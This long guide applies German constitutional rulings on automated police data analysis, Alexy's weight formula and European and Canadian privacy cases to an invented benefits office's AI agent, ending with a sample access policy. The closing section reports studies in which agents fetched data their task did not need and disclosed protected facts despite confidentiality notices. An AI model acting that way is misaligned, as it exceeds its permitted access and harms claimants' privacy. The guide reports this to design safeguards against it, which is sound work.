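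| Less serious | Either an identifiable danger to an interest of at least considerable weight, or a particularly weighty interest with a lower threshold | Specific facts about this person and a considerable loss, or a threat to life, safety or liberty with weaker facts |
| No deeper insight than slower manual work could realistically give | Purpose limitation may be enough | The original purpose, or a law that permits the new one |

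Particularly weighty interests include life, physical safety, liberty and the security of the state. Property counts only in a narrow sense, such as major infrastructure on which society depends. Even at the lowest level, the police need some grounds to analyse personal data, though the court thought that complying with purpose limitation would ensure they had them.

A legislature can therefore either accept strict conditions or make the analysis less intrusive. If it lets the police start on weaker grounds, it has to define the permitted data and methods more narrowly. An overpayment doesn't threaten anyone's life, so a benefits office cannot meet the strict conditions and has to make its analysis less intrusive.

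The court wrote one set of conditions itself. It gave Hesse until 30 September 2023 to replace the defective provision. Until then, the police could continue their precautionary analysis only if specific facts suggested that someone had already committed a particularly serious crime. The police also had to expect similar crimes that would endanger life, physical safety or the security of the state. They had to confirm all this in writing in each case, along with the suitability of the data, and they could not use data from phone tapping, informants or similarly intrusive methods.

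This is close to a specification for a permission check. Before the agent opens a source, the program would check for a written reason, an interest from an approved list and recorded facts about a person. It would refuse any source on a blocked list.

### What counts as an identifiable danger

To establish an identifiable danger, the police need specific facts to support a forecast that, in the individual case, events will lead to the violation of a protected interest and the person they want to investigate will be responsible. Assumptions based only on general experience are not enough.

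If an exceptionally significant interest is at stake, the police may act before they can say with sufficient probability how the harm would come about. The facts must then meet two requirements:

1. They show at least what type of incident might occur, and that it will occur within a foreseeable time.
2. They point to specific people, whom the police can identify well enough to aim the measure at them and largely confine it to them.

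bidt puts this more simply, as facts that at least outline who is planning what and when. Suppose the police learn that a particular man has bought chemicals used in explosives and has asked about the entrances to a festival next month. They do not know his plan, or whether he has one, but they know the type of incident, the rough date and the person. If they know only that terrorists sometimes attack festivals, they have general experience and no identifiable danger.

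The second requirement rules out searching everyone's data to find out who might be dangerous, because the police need to have someone in mind before they start. Likewise, an agent cannot justify a search by what the search finds.

An organisation outside policing can keep this structure and replace the danger with the harm its task is meant to prevent. The benefits office would have to record who is involved (a claimant and another identifiable adult), what might go wrong (an overpayment because of that adult's income) and when (the current benefit period). A generalisation such as "Single parents in this district often hide partners" would not be enough. A letter in which another adult gives the claimant's flat as their address would be a specific fact, though it would not prove the two are a couple.

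The office should also decide which of the agent's findings can count as facts. A register entry may support a further step because a caseworker can verify it. The agent's guess that a claimant is hiding something should not count as a fact, because the agent could then use each guess to authorise the next search.

### Why self-learning systems need the strict conditions

The court allowed the police to use self-learning systems, which it equated with artificial intelligence, if there are special procedural safeguards. But a statute that permits analysis before there is an identifiable danger must explicitly exclude these systems.

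Without an identifiable danger, the limits on data and methods must keep the interference mild. While conventional software can apply a search profile that police officers wrote, a self-learning system refines such profiles or creates new ones, and combines them in later steps of the analysis. A legislature that approved the original method cannot be sure that the limits it set still fit what the system does. The court also warned that the results may become so hard to check that the state can no longer oversee the technology. It was concerned about discrimination, and about private or foreign software that might let outsiders read or manipulate data unnoticed.

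Hamburg had tried to rule out such systems by changing "analysis" to "interpretation" in its draft law, but the court saw no significant difference between the two words. Instructing an agent to "match, not analyse" is similarly weak if the agent still has the tools and data to do both.

A supplier might object that its language model does not learn during use, because developers usually fix a model's parameters before releasing it and processing benefit files does not change them. An agent built on such a model could then work under the lower threshold if "self-learning" is interpreted literally.

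That interpretation overlooks most of the court's concerns. An agent that decides on its own that an empty flat is suspicious has created a search profile, even though its parameters have not changed. It has also evaluated a person, and a caseworker may be unable to tell why. If the agent keeps notes from one household to the next, it can also learn in the ordinary sense of the word. Even fixed parameters would not remove the need for safeguards, because the court said that rigidly programmed software can also be too complex to scrutinise and that intrusive methods need a protective legal framework in either case. It is safer to treat any agent that chooses its own criteria or next steps as a self-learning system.

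The Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers, goes further in a statement to the court in a pending case about Hesse's revised law. The law allows only reliable methods that are largely free of errors and discrimination. In the statement, *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*, Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx (2026) argue that today's language models cannot meet that standard. They cite the models' error rates and say that the results are not reliably reproducible or traceable.

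The point about errors depends on the task and may weaken with each new model. The other two points are harder to answer. If an office keeps using the same version of a model and saves everything it writes, it can see what the agent did in a particular case, but not necessarily why the agent treated two similar households differently. A claimant needs to know why in order to contest the result.

Language models can still do useful work below the strict threshold if they do not choose whom to investigate or what to infer. A caseworker could type a request in ordinary language, and the model could turn it into one of several approved queries. Conventional software would then run the query, and the model could draft a letter from the result.

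Using a model only to find out whether a handwritten claim form mentions another adult is a borderline case. A strict reading of the judgment would exclude this because the system uses artificial intelligence. Outside policing, it seems reasonable to allow it if the model quotes the relevant line and a caseworker checks that line before acting on it, because the model is then doing little more than a search.

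### From the court's factors to agent settings

In this table, the second and third columns summarise the judgment, and the last column adapts it for the benefits office.

| Factor | Less severe (the court) | More severe (the court) | Agent setting (translation, not from the court) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | Little data from narrowly defined sources | Unlimited data | The agent can read only the fields on a list |
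| Type of data | No biometric data | Any type | No photographs or voice recordings |
| Source | The authority's own data | Other authorities, social networks | Each outside source needs separate approval |
| People | Suspects and their close contacts | People who gave no reason for suspicion | Software removes details about children, visitors and neighbours first |
| Retention | Comparison takes seconds, with no action on non-matches | Large amounts of data kept for long periods | Software deletes non-matches and their notes the same day |
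| Loading | Staff add files by hand | Software loads databases automatically | A caseworker attaches the files for each case |
| Internet | No connection | Connection | No web search or browser |
| Starting point | A known person or fact | An open search for patterns | Every query needs a claim number |
| Automated steps | A fixed limit before a human intervenes | Many linked steps | The agent stops after one lookup |
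| Self-learning | Excluded | The system refines or creates profiles | A fixed rule makes the match, and the agent cannot add criteria |
| Scrutiny | People can find and correct errors | Nobody can retrace the result | Each statement names the record and field behind it |
| Subject of the result | Places | Particular people | Reports on common mistakes contain no names |
| Kind of result | A match | A machine evaluation of a person | "The register shows an adult not on the form", with no risk score |
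| Consequences | Conditions on using the result | Further measures against uninvolved people | The only permitted next step is to ask the claimant |

Some settings are more reliable than others. Software can easily enforce the requirement for a claim number, but it may fail to remove every mention of a neighbour from a long letter. A limit on steps also needs a limit on sources, because a single look at a medical file can reveal more than ten register lookups would.

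Under these settings, the agent stops after one lookup, so it will miss cases that further lookups would find, and caseworkers must spend time attaching files by hand. A legislature accepts similar drawbacks when it restricts police software. In exchange for these limits, the office can use the agent without having to show an identifiable danger.

A grade applies only to the configuration assessed. Kurz and colleagues point out that two very different systems could both comply with Hesse's law, and that configuration, training and updates determine how deeply the software interferes with people's rights. If an update gives the benefits office's agent a browser, the agent therefore needs a new grade as well as a new accuracy test.

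### Grading the benefits office's four options

Option A, the letter to every claimant, has the lowest grade for intrusiveness because the office asks people openly, they know what they are telling it, and the agent analyses almost nothing. The office still needs legal authority to ask. The grade would rise if the agent drew conclusions about people who did not reply, because a machine would then be evaluating their honesty.

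Option B uses another authority's data and covers 99,000 people who have no undeclared partner, but its other features can be mild. It starts from a known claimant and an address, takes one step and can end with a match. The office can delete non-matches immediately and tell claimants on the claim form that it checks the register.

Looking up addresses also passes the comparison with manual work. If a clerk needs two minutes per address, 100,000 lookups take about 3,300 hours, or roughly a year's work for two clerks, which an office of this size could realistically do. Purpose limitation may therefore be enough, provided a law permits the office to use the register for this purpose.

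This applies only if the agent reports "an adult whom the claim form does not mention". If it infers that the adult is a partner, it has evaluated two people's relationship. In the court's terms, that is at least a "less serious" interference, and the office would need specific facts about the household before the agent could make that inference.

The grade for option C depends on how detailed the water data is. Daily readings over a year would show when people get up, go away or have guests, and reconstructing their habits over such a long period would be a serious interference. One annual total per household reveals much less, but the interference is still at the middle level because the agent has to estimate the number of residents from a private company's data instead of finding a match.

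At that level, the office has no particularly weighty interest to rely on, so it needs specific facts about a household. It also has to show that the possible overpayment is considerable, which a few euros a month would not be. It could open the annual totals for some of the 1,500 households that option B flags, but not for all 100,000 claimants. A caseworker would first have to confirm the mismatch and judge the amount large enough.

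This restriction removes most of the reason for choosing option C. Option C found 160 more undeclared partners than option B, but they live in households that the register check did not flag. With the threshold in place, caseworkers could use the water data only to sort through the 1,500 existing flags, 900 of which are wrong. Asking the claimants would probably settle those cases more reliably.

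Option D is a serious interference for several independent reasons. The agent searches the internet, chooses its own steps, reads about friends and relatives, and can infer a pregnancy or a religion along the way. To justify this, the office would have to show an identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest, and correct benefit payments are not such an interest, however large the total sum. Deleting the notes sooner or giving fewer people access would not change this. The office has to remove the posts, which turns option D back into option C.

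A German court might be more lenient with a benefits office than with the police, because a letter from a caseworker is less frightening than a police investigation. But it might also treat the office's ability to stop someone's payments as a severe consequence. The grades are therefore based on an analogy with the court's reasoning, and a judge could reach a different result, especially for option C.

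### How little legislatures have used these controls

Since the judgment, Germany has seen many new laws and bills on police data analysis, and Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, reports that constitutional complaints are already pending against two of them. Many specialists think the legislatures have ignored much of the court's advice. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, write that the court explained at length how to control severity, and that they cannot understand why lawmakers have made so little use of it. They consider choosing which databases to include an especially effective control.

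In *Geplante digitale Ermittlungsbefugnisse gehen zu weit* (Datenschutzkonferenz, 2026), Germany's data protection authorities called the federal government's proposals unconstitutional in their present form. They want graduated powers of the kind the court described, with limits on the data, the methods and the occasions for using them. They also suggest excluding artificial intelligence that people cannot control throughout. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, objects that the federal drafts would not stop officers from searching an entire body of data for one item.

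A federal bill published by the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, takes almost the opposite approach to the court's list of controls. It describes its powers as neutral towards technologies and products, and it would let the police test and train IT products, including self-learning systems.

The legislatures have a possible defence. The court expressly left open whether a law must restrict data and methods at all if it already requires an identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest. A legislature could accept that strict threshold and leave data and methods unrestricted. But this defence works only if the police reserve the software for such cases. Kurz and colleagues cite journalists who found that the Hesse police use theirs about 15,000 times a year, or roughly 60 times per working day, and conclude that it has become an everyday tool. The police used it about as often before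 the judgment.

Some critics object to the merging of data that precedes any analysis. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argues that permanently merging police databases is already a serious interference, because the merged data includes victims, witnesses and uninvolved people. Botta considers the laws unconstitutional for this reason alone, since they set neither retention periods nor conditions for storing the data. BlnBDI (2025), Berlin's data protection commissioner, objected similarly to a draft law that let the police merge data without any precondition and applied the threshold only when they analysed it.

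An organisation can easily make the same mistake with an agent. To make searches faster, engineers often build an index of all the files the agent might need. If the benefits office indexed its claimants' files together with the register and the water data, it would have merged everyone's data before a caseworker asked the first question. A permission check on individual queries would come too late to prevent the merger.

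Hiding results does not solve the problem either. Journalists cited by Kurz and colleagues report that Hesse kept feeding the same data into its system after the judgment and only hid some hits from officers. An output filter on the benefits office's agent would have the same weakness, because the agent would still read the water data.

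## Weighing the gain against the intrusion

Grading an inference shows how strong its justification has to be, but not whether paying benefits correctly is a good enough reason to read someone's posts. Chief Justice McLachlin wanted courts to leave that comparison to the balancing step, where critics have long complained that judges simply announce the result. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy tried to show that balancing has a structure other people can check, and expressed it as a formula.

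### Alexy's weight formula

In *On Balancing and Subsumption*, Alexy (2003) starts from what he calls the Law of Balancing: the more a measure harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one. His simplest example is a German case about health warnings on tobacco products. The Federal Constitutional Court called the outcome obvious because printing a warning is a minor burden on a manufacturer's freedom to do business, while the health risks of smoking are serious.

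For harder cases, Alexy gives each side three scores, multiplies them, and divides one product by the other:

weight of privacy against the aim = (I × W × R for privacy) ÷ (I × W × R for the aim)

- I is the degree of interference: 1 (light), 2 (moderate) or 4 (serious). For privacy, it measures how deeply the measure intrudes. For the aim, it measures how much the aim would suffer without the measure.
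- W is the abstract weight of a principle, apart from any particular case, with the same three scores. Life, for example, has a higher abstract weight than the general freedom to do as one likes. If both principles weigh the same, W cancels out.
- R is the reliability of the factual assumptions: 1 (reliable), ½ (plausible) or ¼ (not evidently false).

If the result is above 1, privacy outweighs the aim and the measure is disproportionate. If it is below 1, the measure passes, and exactly 1 is a tie. R comes from a second rule, which requires more certain facts to justify a more serious interference.

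Alexy does not believe anyone can measure rights precisely. He thinks a nine-grade scale is sometimes possible, but that finer divisions make no sense because nobody knows what a "seriously slightly moderate" interference would be.

### Scoring the benefits office's options

Suppose the invented benefits office treats privacy and correct payments as equally important in the abstract, so every W is 1. Option D seriously interferes with privacy, so privacy scores 4. Reliability on the privacy side is 1 because the agent would certainly read the posts. The office considers correct payments moderately important, so that aim scores 2. Only about 14% of D's flags are right, so the office rates the assumption that D will help as only plausible.

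Option B is a light interference as long as the agent reports only an adult whom the claim form does not mention. A caseworker can verify that report, so the office gives it a reliability of 1.

Option D: (4 × 1) ÷ (2 × ½) = 4

Option B: (1 × 1) ÷ (2 × 1) = ½

D fails and B passes. Suppose a manager who wants to use D disputes two of the scores. The manager thinks the interference is only moderate because the claimants published the posts themselves. The manager also points out that a pilot found 800 partners, so the benefit is no longer a guess.

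| Scores for option D | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (4 × 1) ÷ (2 × ½) | 4: fails |
| Interference lowered to 2 | (2 × 1) ÷ (2 × ½) | 2: fails |
| Reliability of the aim's assumption raised to 1 | (4 × 1) ÷ (2 × 1) | 2: fails |
| Both changes | (2 × 1) ÷ (2 × 1) | 1: tie |

Every score is a power of two, so moving one score by one grade doubles or halves the result. D is therefore two grades from a tie, and B is one. If the agent in option B infers that the second adult is a partner, the interference becomes moderate and B ties too.

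The manager's argument about the posts is weak, because the German severity factors make option D a serious interference even though the posts are public. The argument about the pilot is better, because a careful pilot does make the claim that D finds 800 partners reliable, even though each individual flag is still doubtful. The formula then has no obvious place for the 4,950 people D wrongly flags. The office could count them as part of the interference with privacy, but D already has the highest score there.

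The result is therefore only as reliable as the grades. *Alexy's Theory of Proportionality*, a critique, warns that people could choose numbers that give the result they want. An office can make this harder by grading each option before anyone calculates the result, and by assigning the grading to someone who does not run the project.

Alexy also works backwards through the formula to infer what a court must have assumed. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the criminal ban on cannabis although it considered the legislature's factual assumptions merely "maintainable", which corresponds to ½. Even if the danger to public health scored 4, multiplying it by ½ gives only 2. The court must therefore have seen the ban as at most a moderate interference with liberty.

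The benefits office can do the same. If it approves option D with an aim of 2 and a reliability of ½, it assumes that reading everyone's posts is a light interference. A reviewer can ask whoever approved the project to defend that assumption, which is easier to discuss than the number.

The office should also score the aim carefully, because the score depends on what the office would lose without the measure. If it would otherwise use option B, it would lose 200 partners by giving up D, rather than 800. The aim should then probably score 1, which raises the result for D to 8.

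For Alexy, a tie means that the constitution leaves the choice open, which gives a legislature more freedom. The benefits office has to justify what its agent infers, so it should treat a tie as a failure.

### How courts weigh without numbers

Judges do not decide cases by calculating with Alexy's formula. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* argues that his theory only partly describes the German court's decisions and fits poorly with those that strike down a statute. In the leading privacy judgments from Strasbourg and Canada, judges also consider factors that the formula leaves out.

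In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the authorities had kept the fingerprints, cell samples and DNA profiles of two people with no convictions. One was a minor acquitted of attempted robbery. The other had been accused of harassing his partner, but the authorities discontinued the case. English law allowed the police to keep the material indefinitely.

The government's statistics showed that many DNA profiles the police would previously have destroyed had matched traces from crime scenes. The European Court of Human Rights noted that the figures did not show how many matches led to convictions, or whether indefinite storage had made those convictions possible. In most of the individual cases the government cited, the trace was already in the database when the police took the suspect's DNA, so they could have found the match without keeping anything afterwards. The court still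 accepted that the larger database had helped to detect and prevent crime.

The court then decided unanimously that the scheme did not strike a fair balance. The power covered people of any age and even minor offences, with no time limit and few ways to get the material removed. Scotland kept the DNA of unconvicted people only if they were adults charged with violent or sexual offences, and then for three years with a possible extension of two. The court also worried about stigma, because the scheme treated innocent people like convicted ones. When the government argued that the United Kingdom was ahead of other countries in using DNA, the court replied that a state claiming such a pioneering role "bears special responsibility for striking the right balance". A court could give the same answer to an office that is among the first to use an agent on its claimants.

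The reasoning in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) is closer to Alexy's. In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of an arrested activist. The police found pictures of him on a public Telegram channel, identified him in less than two days and arrested him at an underground station later that week. A Moscow court fined him about €283 for not notifying the authorities of his protest. Russia did not deny using facial recognition, and the Strasbourg court accepted that the police had used it.

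The judges first considered the level of interference, which they called particularly intrusive, and noted that the data revealed a political opinion. The interference therefore needed a high level of justification, and the use of live cameras to find the man needed the highest. The authorities were pursuing only a minor offence that had endangered nobody. On Alexy's scale, this would be 4 against 1. In *Glukhin v. Russia*, a comment on the judgment, Cocito (2024) points out that the ruling does not rule out facial recognition altogether. The court said it was deciding only whether the authorities had been justified in processing this man's data.

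In *Alberta (Information and Privacy Commissioner) v. United Food and Commercial Workers* (2013), however, the Supreme Court of Canada held that free expression outweighed privacy. During a 305-day strike, a union filmed and photographed people crossing its picket line and put up signs warning that the pictures might appear on a website. Several of them complained. Alberta's privacy statute generally prohibited organisations from collecting personal information without consent and made no exception for strikes.

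The Supreme Court of Canada called the protection of personal information "quasi-constitutional" and accepted that the statute served an important aim. But the pictures showed people in public and revealed nothing intimate about them, while persuading the public not to cross a picket line is a central part of a union's freedom of expression. The court found the restriction on that expression disproportionate. It gave Alberta 12 months to repair the statute and later added six more. The judges went from rational connection to this final comparison without ruling separately on minimal impairment, which may be why the Department of Justice Canada counts only *K.R.J.* as a case in which a law passed every earlier step and failed at the last.

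The Russian and Canadian cases both involved pictures of people in public places, but the intrusion was much more serious in Moscow, where the police used the pictures to identify a man, find him and punish him for a political act. The Canadian union wanted to win public support. If an agent could name everyone in the union's photographs, the Canadian case would be much more like the Russian one.

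In all three cases, the law also failed to distinguish minor situations from serious ones. The English police could keep DNA whatever the offence, Russian law allowed biometric processing for any offence, and Alberta's statute protected almost all personal information regardless of context. Alexy's formula cannot capture this failure because it scores one measure in one situation.

A blanket limit on an agent can cause the same problem. Suppose the benefits office forbids its agent to read any social media. A claimant whose partner has moved out might want to submit a public post as evidence. The rule would then harm the person it is meant to protect, so the office needs an exception for material that claimants submit themselves.

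### Objections to balancing

In *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality*, Alexy answers two objections by the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. One is that balancing deprives rights of their force. If privacy is just one consideration among many, a large enough public benefit can outweigh it, and the right no longer has priority over ordinary policy goals.

Alexy replies that rights become harder to override as the interference gets worse. In *On Balancing and Subsumption*, he illustrates this with the nine-grade scale, on which each grade counts twice as much as the one below it. Life imprisonment for throwing away a cigar stub would give liberty a weight of 256. Numbering the grades from 1 to 9 and subtracting them would give only 8. He adds that no reason is likely to justify the most extreme violations, such as those that attack someone's dignity.

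But doubling the scores does not change which side wins when only two principles compete, because the quotient is above 1 exactly when the difference is above 0. On the simple scale, even a serious interference with privacy only ties with an aim that is equally serious and certain. Habermas is therefore right that the formula contains no absolute limit. An organisation can add one by listing inferences that are forbidden whatever the gain. The benefits office, for example, could forbid its agent to infer a pregnancy or someone's religion.

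Habermas's other objection is that balancing takes judges out of the realm of right and wrong. He thought they had no rational standards for balancing and so did it "arbitrarily or unreflectively". Alexy answers with a case about the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which had called a paraplegic army officer a "born Murderer" and later a "cripple". A lower court ordered the magazine to pay him DM 12,000. The Federal Constitutional Court considered the award a serious interference with free expression, which only an equally serious injury could justify.

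The court considered the first insult moderate at most, because the magazine had given similar labels to other people, including "born Citizen" for the federal president. It considered the second serious because it was humiliating, and found that only the second could justify damages. The court gave reasons for both grades, so people who disagree can examine and dispute them.

Another objection is that the gain and the intrusion are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale exists for comparing them. An insult and a sum of money, for example, seem to have very little in common. Alexy accepts that nobody can compare such things directly, so he compares how much each matters under the constitution, using the same rough grades for both. This works reasonably well for a benefits office, which has a public task to set against its claimants' privacy. A company would first have to explain its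 aim in terms of something the constitution protects, such as the freedom to do business, and could not simply rely on its expected profit.

The legal scholar Stavros Tsakyrakis rejects proportionality review altogether. His working paper *Proportionality* calls it a misguided quest for precision and objectivity. In *Total Freedom*, he suggests that judges use it because it eases their anxiety about whether their decisions are legitimate, and concludes that "we are better off without it". Law and Other Things' *Proportionality as a Standard of Rights Review* introduces a reply that defends proportionality.

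Alexy answers the charge of false precision by saying that the numbers only illustrate judgments, which people still have to make and justify. *Una vez más* accepts his two rules of balancing but criticises the arithmetic. That seems the most useful view for an organisation, which can require stronger reasons and more certain facts for more serious intrusions without dividing one number by another.

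Tsakyrakis's worry is more serious for software than for courts, though. Judges publish their reasons, whereas a dashboard might show a manager only "0.5, approved". If an office uses the formula, it should store the reason for each grade with the grade and show both to anyone who relies on the result.

### Who should do the weighing

*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) distinguishes definitional balancing, which produces general rules for later cases, from case-by-case balancing. With definitional balancing, people decide in advance which of an agent's inferences are worth the intrusion, and software applies their decision. With case-by-case balancing, the language model itself could weigh the gain against the intrusion for each household.

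Rules are predictable, and claimants can challenge them before the agent acts. But they fit unusual cases badly, as the Canadian strike shows. A model can take every detail into account, but it would be judging its own request for more data, with no claimant to object. The choice between rules and a model's judgment therefore depends a good deal on how well and how consistently models weigh the gain against the intrusion.

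In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, since replaced by newer models, on recent European Court of Human Rights cases about free expression. In these cases, as in privacy cases, the court must decide whether an interference was "necessary in a democratic society". The model read the facts, wrote an assessment and predicted whether the court had found a violation. In one version it received no guidance, in another it followed a legal expert's description of the steps, and in another it worked out the steps from the court's official guide. Three senior law students compared its answers with the real judgments in 22 cases.

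The model nearly always went through the right steps. When it had the expert's description, the students rated the completeness of its reasoning at 4.45 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.95 without guidance. However, its predictions did not improve. It was right in 18 of the 22 cases without guidance and in 17 with either kind of guidance. Someone who always guessed "violation" would also have been right in 17.

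The students found the model's most serious weaknesses in the balancing step. One case concerned printouts and photocopies sent to a Turkish prisoner. The court accepted that outsiders could hide messages in them and that prison staff could not reasonably check large numbers of pages. The model missed this practical point. In other cases, it hedged where the court had reached a firm conclusion.

Three other models also graded the answers. Their completeness scores agreed with each other more than the students' scores did, but correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). The correlations may be low partly because nearly all the students' scores were high, which left little variation to match. Even so, an office should not take agreement between several models as proof that their assessment of a case is sound.

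Raina and colleagues measured the quality of the reasoning. Other experiments test whether models decide the same case the same way each time. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) repeatedly asked models which side should win in 500 difficult questions from real disputes. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes changed their answer to an identical question, even at the setting that makes output most predictable. These models are now old, and the questions covered legal disputes in general rather than balancing.

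*LLMs on Trial* (2025) also found considerable inconsistency in every model it tested. In one analysis, changing a label, such as a personal characteristic of someone in the case, altered the output for about 18% of court documents. Fourteen of 15 models showed significant bias overall.

*Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) covers a task closer to the benefits office's work, deciding whether to grant disability benefits. Both the models and the human experts were inconsistent. The models scored much higher than the experts on a questionnaire about intellectual humility (averaging 41.4 against 29.0), but humility was not associated with consistent decisions in either group. An agent that writes "this is a difficult case and I may be wrong" therefore may not be a careful judge.

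Human judges are also an imperfect standard. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) built simple models of how individual judges decide. The models of one judge had error rates of around 6% on that judge's own cases, but some were wrong more than half the time on another judge's cases. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) argues that AI has an advantage here because people can measure a model's uncertainty and decide when to trust it. It concedes that this needs more work, since two measures of confidence disagreed sharply in one study.

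If the measures improve, an office could let a model handle clear cases and send uncertain ones to a person. But a fixed rule also works well for clear cases. The model's judgment would be most useful in borderline cases, where it is hardest to check. *LEXam* (2025), which used models to grade law exams, found the largest gaps between models and human graders on answers that the humans themselves disagreed about.

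The benefits office should therefore have people weigh the gain against the intrusion in advance, once for each kind of inference in the register. The agent then applies the result and passes anything that does not fit to a caseworker. A model can help by drafting arguments for and against each option before people assign the grades, as long as they remember that it may argue one side better than the other. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) examines a related risk for models that act as judges, by giving them opposing arguments written by other models.

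An office that still wants a model to weigh individual cases should test it first. It could submit the same household file 20 times, changing only the claimant's name and the order of the documents, and count how often the grade changes. If the model rated option B's interference as moderate instead of light in one run out of ten, about 150 of the 1,500 households that B flags would move from a pass to a tie, and nobody could explain to those claimants why.

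## Enforcing the limits while the agent runs

The invented benefits office has chosen option B and decided which statements its agent may produce about claimants. It could write these decisions into the agent's instructions, but this approach only partly worked when Zhang and colleagues tried it with five models. Their benchmark measures how often agents fetch data that a task does not need. A privacy instruction tailored to the benchmark cut the share of cases with excess data from 20.6% to 11.8% for GPT-5.1 and from 48.2% to 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In every model, the share remained more than half of what it had been without the instruction.

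Warnings inside the data were no more reliable. Some test records carried a confidentiality notice, and in those cases five of the ten agents disclosed protected facts noticeably more often, while only three did so noticeably less often. The cases differed in other ways too, so the notices may not have caused the increase. But even GPT-5.1, one of the three that disclosed less, recognised the notice in its reasoning and fetched the data anyway. Ordinary software around the model should therefore enforce the important limits, whatever the model does.

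### Where the limits can sit

The simplest limit is to block the agent's access to a source. The office gives the agent no account with the water company and no internet connection, which enforces the result of the necessity test because option B needs neither. The office can also restrict individual fields. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, the agent could request either two laboratory values or a patient's whole record, which included a national identity number and home address. The office could remove the option to request the whole record. But restricting sources doesn't limit what the agent infers from the data it may read. For example, it could still infer a person's likely religion from their surname alone.

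*ActGov* (2026) describes a permission-checking program that intercepts each tool call the model proposes. The program allows the call only if it stays within the minimum permissions for the task and breaks no other rule. A language model may help classify details of the call, but it does not make the decision. The office can apply its threshold for interference by having the program check for an open claim and the required facts before the agent reads anything. The program can confirm that a caseworker recorded a fact, but not that the fact is true.

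*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) adds a short-lived certificate for each request that gives the agent access only to the tools the request justifies. The certificate does not prove that every later use of the data will stay within the purpose.

Provenance labels enforce purpose limitation by restricting how data is used later. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes software that labels a whole tool result or its individual fields, passes the labels on to whatever the agent derives from that data, and checks them before the next tool call. *SPA* (2026) merges the labels of all the inputs to a step and tests the merged label against the tool's policy. The merged label passes exactly when each input would pass by itself. The office therefore needs a separate rule against aggregation, because it might allow the agent to use the register and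 the water readings for different tasks but never to combine them.

Labels become much less precise inside a language model, because software cannot tell which parts of the input influenced the output. For now, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), the only option is to treat the output as carrying every label from the input. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls the result "label explosion". For example, if a claim form mentions an illness, everything the agent writes after reading it counts as health data, so a rule against health data in letters would block every letter.

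*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes how to avoid this by storing tool results in variables that the planning model cannot read. The planner could then write "compare the adults in A with the adults in B" without seeing a name. Designers use this technique to protect the planner from untrusted text, but it would also hide personal data from the planner.

A cap on linking steps limits severity, as the German court suggested. It is easy to build because a counter outside the model can stop the agent after a set number of lookups. The AEPD includes hard step limits in its recommended measures. Lookups should be counted separately for each claimant. A count kept for each agent or session would not carry over when a second agent continues where the first one stopped.

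Output checks enforce the suitability and balancing decisions by letting through only statements that passed both. A list of permitted statements works better than a search for forbidden words, because the search misses hints. Even a strict list cannot show why the agent chose one permitted statement over another.

Memory rules stop an agent from using data once the data's purpose has ended. In *From Rights to Runtime*, an opinion piece for developers, Navaie proposes giving each item in an agent's memory a purpose and an expiry date. Deleting the item would also remove it from transcripts, summaries, search indexes and partners' systems, with backups following later. The software would issue a receipt only when all of them had confirmed the deletion. The AEPD recommends separate memories for separate cases where appropriate, and notes that switching off storage is different from telling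 an agent to ignore what it has stored.

Deletion is hard in practice. In *Agents That Know Too Much*, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) surveyed privacy controls for agents and found none that deletes or revokes data already written to a memory or index. Option B does not need the agent to remember anything from one claim to the next, so the office can avoid most of this problem by giving the agent no lasting memory. The office still has to delete the results of each check.

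### A policy for option B

Navaie includes a short program for a permission check that blocks everything by default. It looks up the rule for a particular purpose and destination, and blocks the request if there is no rule or if the request contains an unlisted field. It can also remove a field and let the rest through. In Navaie's example, a travel agent sends a hotel the city and dates but not the passport number. The office can write its own policy in the same way:

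```
PURPOSE     Pay the right amount in the current benefit period
DEFAULT     Block anything this policy does not allow

READ        Claim form: claim number, address, household section
            Population register: names and birth dates of adults
            at that address
REMOVE      Children, previous addresses, religion
CONDITIONS  The claim is open
            A caseworker has attached the claim form
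            Every item has a complete provenance label
COMBINE     Claim form and register only, for the same address,
            using the fixed matching rule
STEPS       One register lookup per claim and benefit period,
            counted across all agents
STATE       "No unlisted adult", "Unlisted adult" or "Unclear",
            with the record and field behind the statement
SEND TO     The caseworker for this claim
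ASK FIRST   A caseworker decides if names nearly match, if more than
            six adults share the address, or if the agent requests
            a second lookup
DELETE      "No unlisted adult": same day
            Other results: when the caseworker closes the case
MEMORY      None between claims
```

The language model reads the household section, requests the lookup and prepares a standard letter. Conventional software does the matching. After the software deletes the result, the step counter needs to keep only the claim number and the date of the lookup.

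**A permitted register match.** The agent asks for everyone registered at the address on claim 4471, including their previous addresses. The program finds a rule for the register, an open claim, an attached form, complete labels and an unused lookup. It removes the previous addresses from the request and lets the rest through. The register returns the claimant, a man born in 1984 and a girl born in 2017. The program removes the girl from the results and applies the matching rule. The man is not on the claim form, so the caseworker receives the result "Unlisted adult" with a reference to the register entry. The caseworker can then ask the claimant who the man is.

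**A refused social media search.** The agent proposes to search social media for the man's name to find out whether he and the claimant are a couple. The policy has no rule for social media, so the program blocks the search even if nobody foresaw this request.

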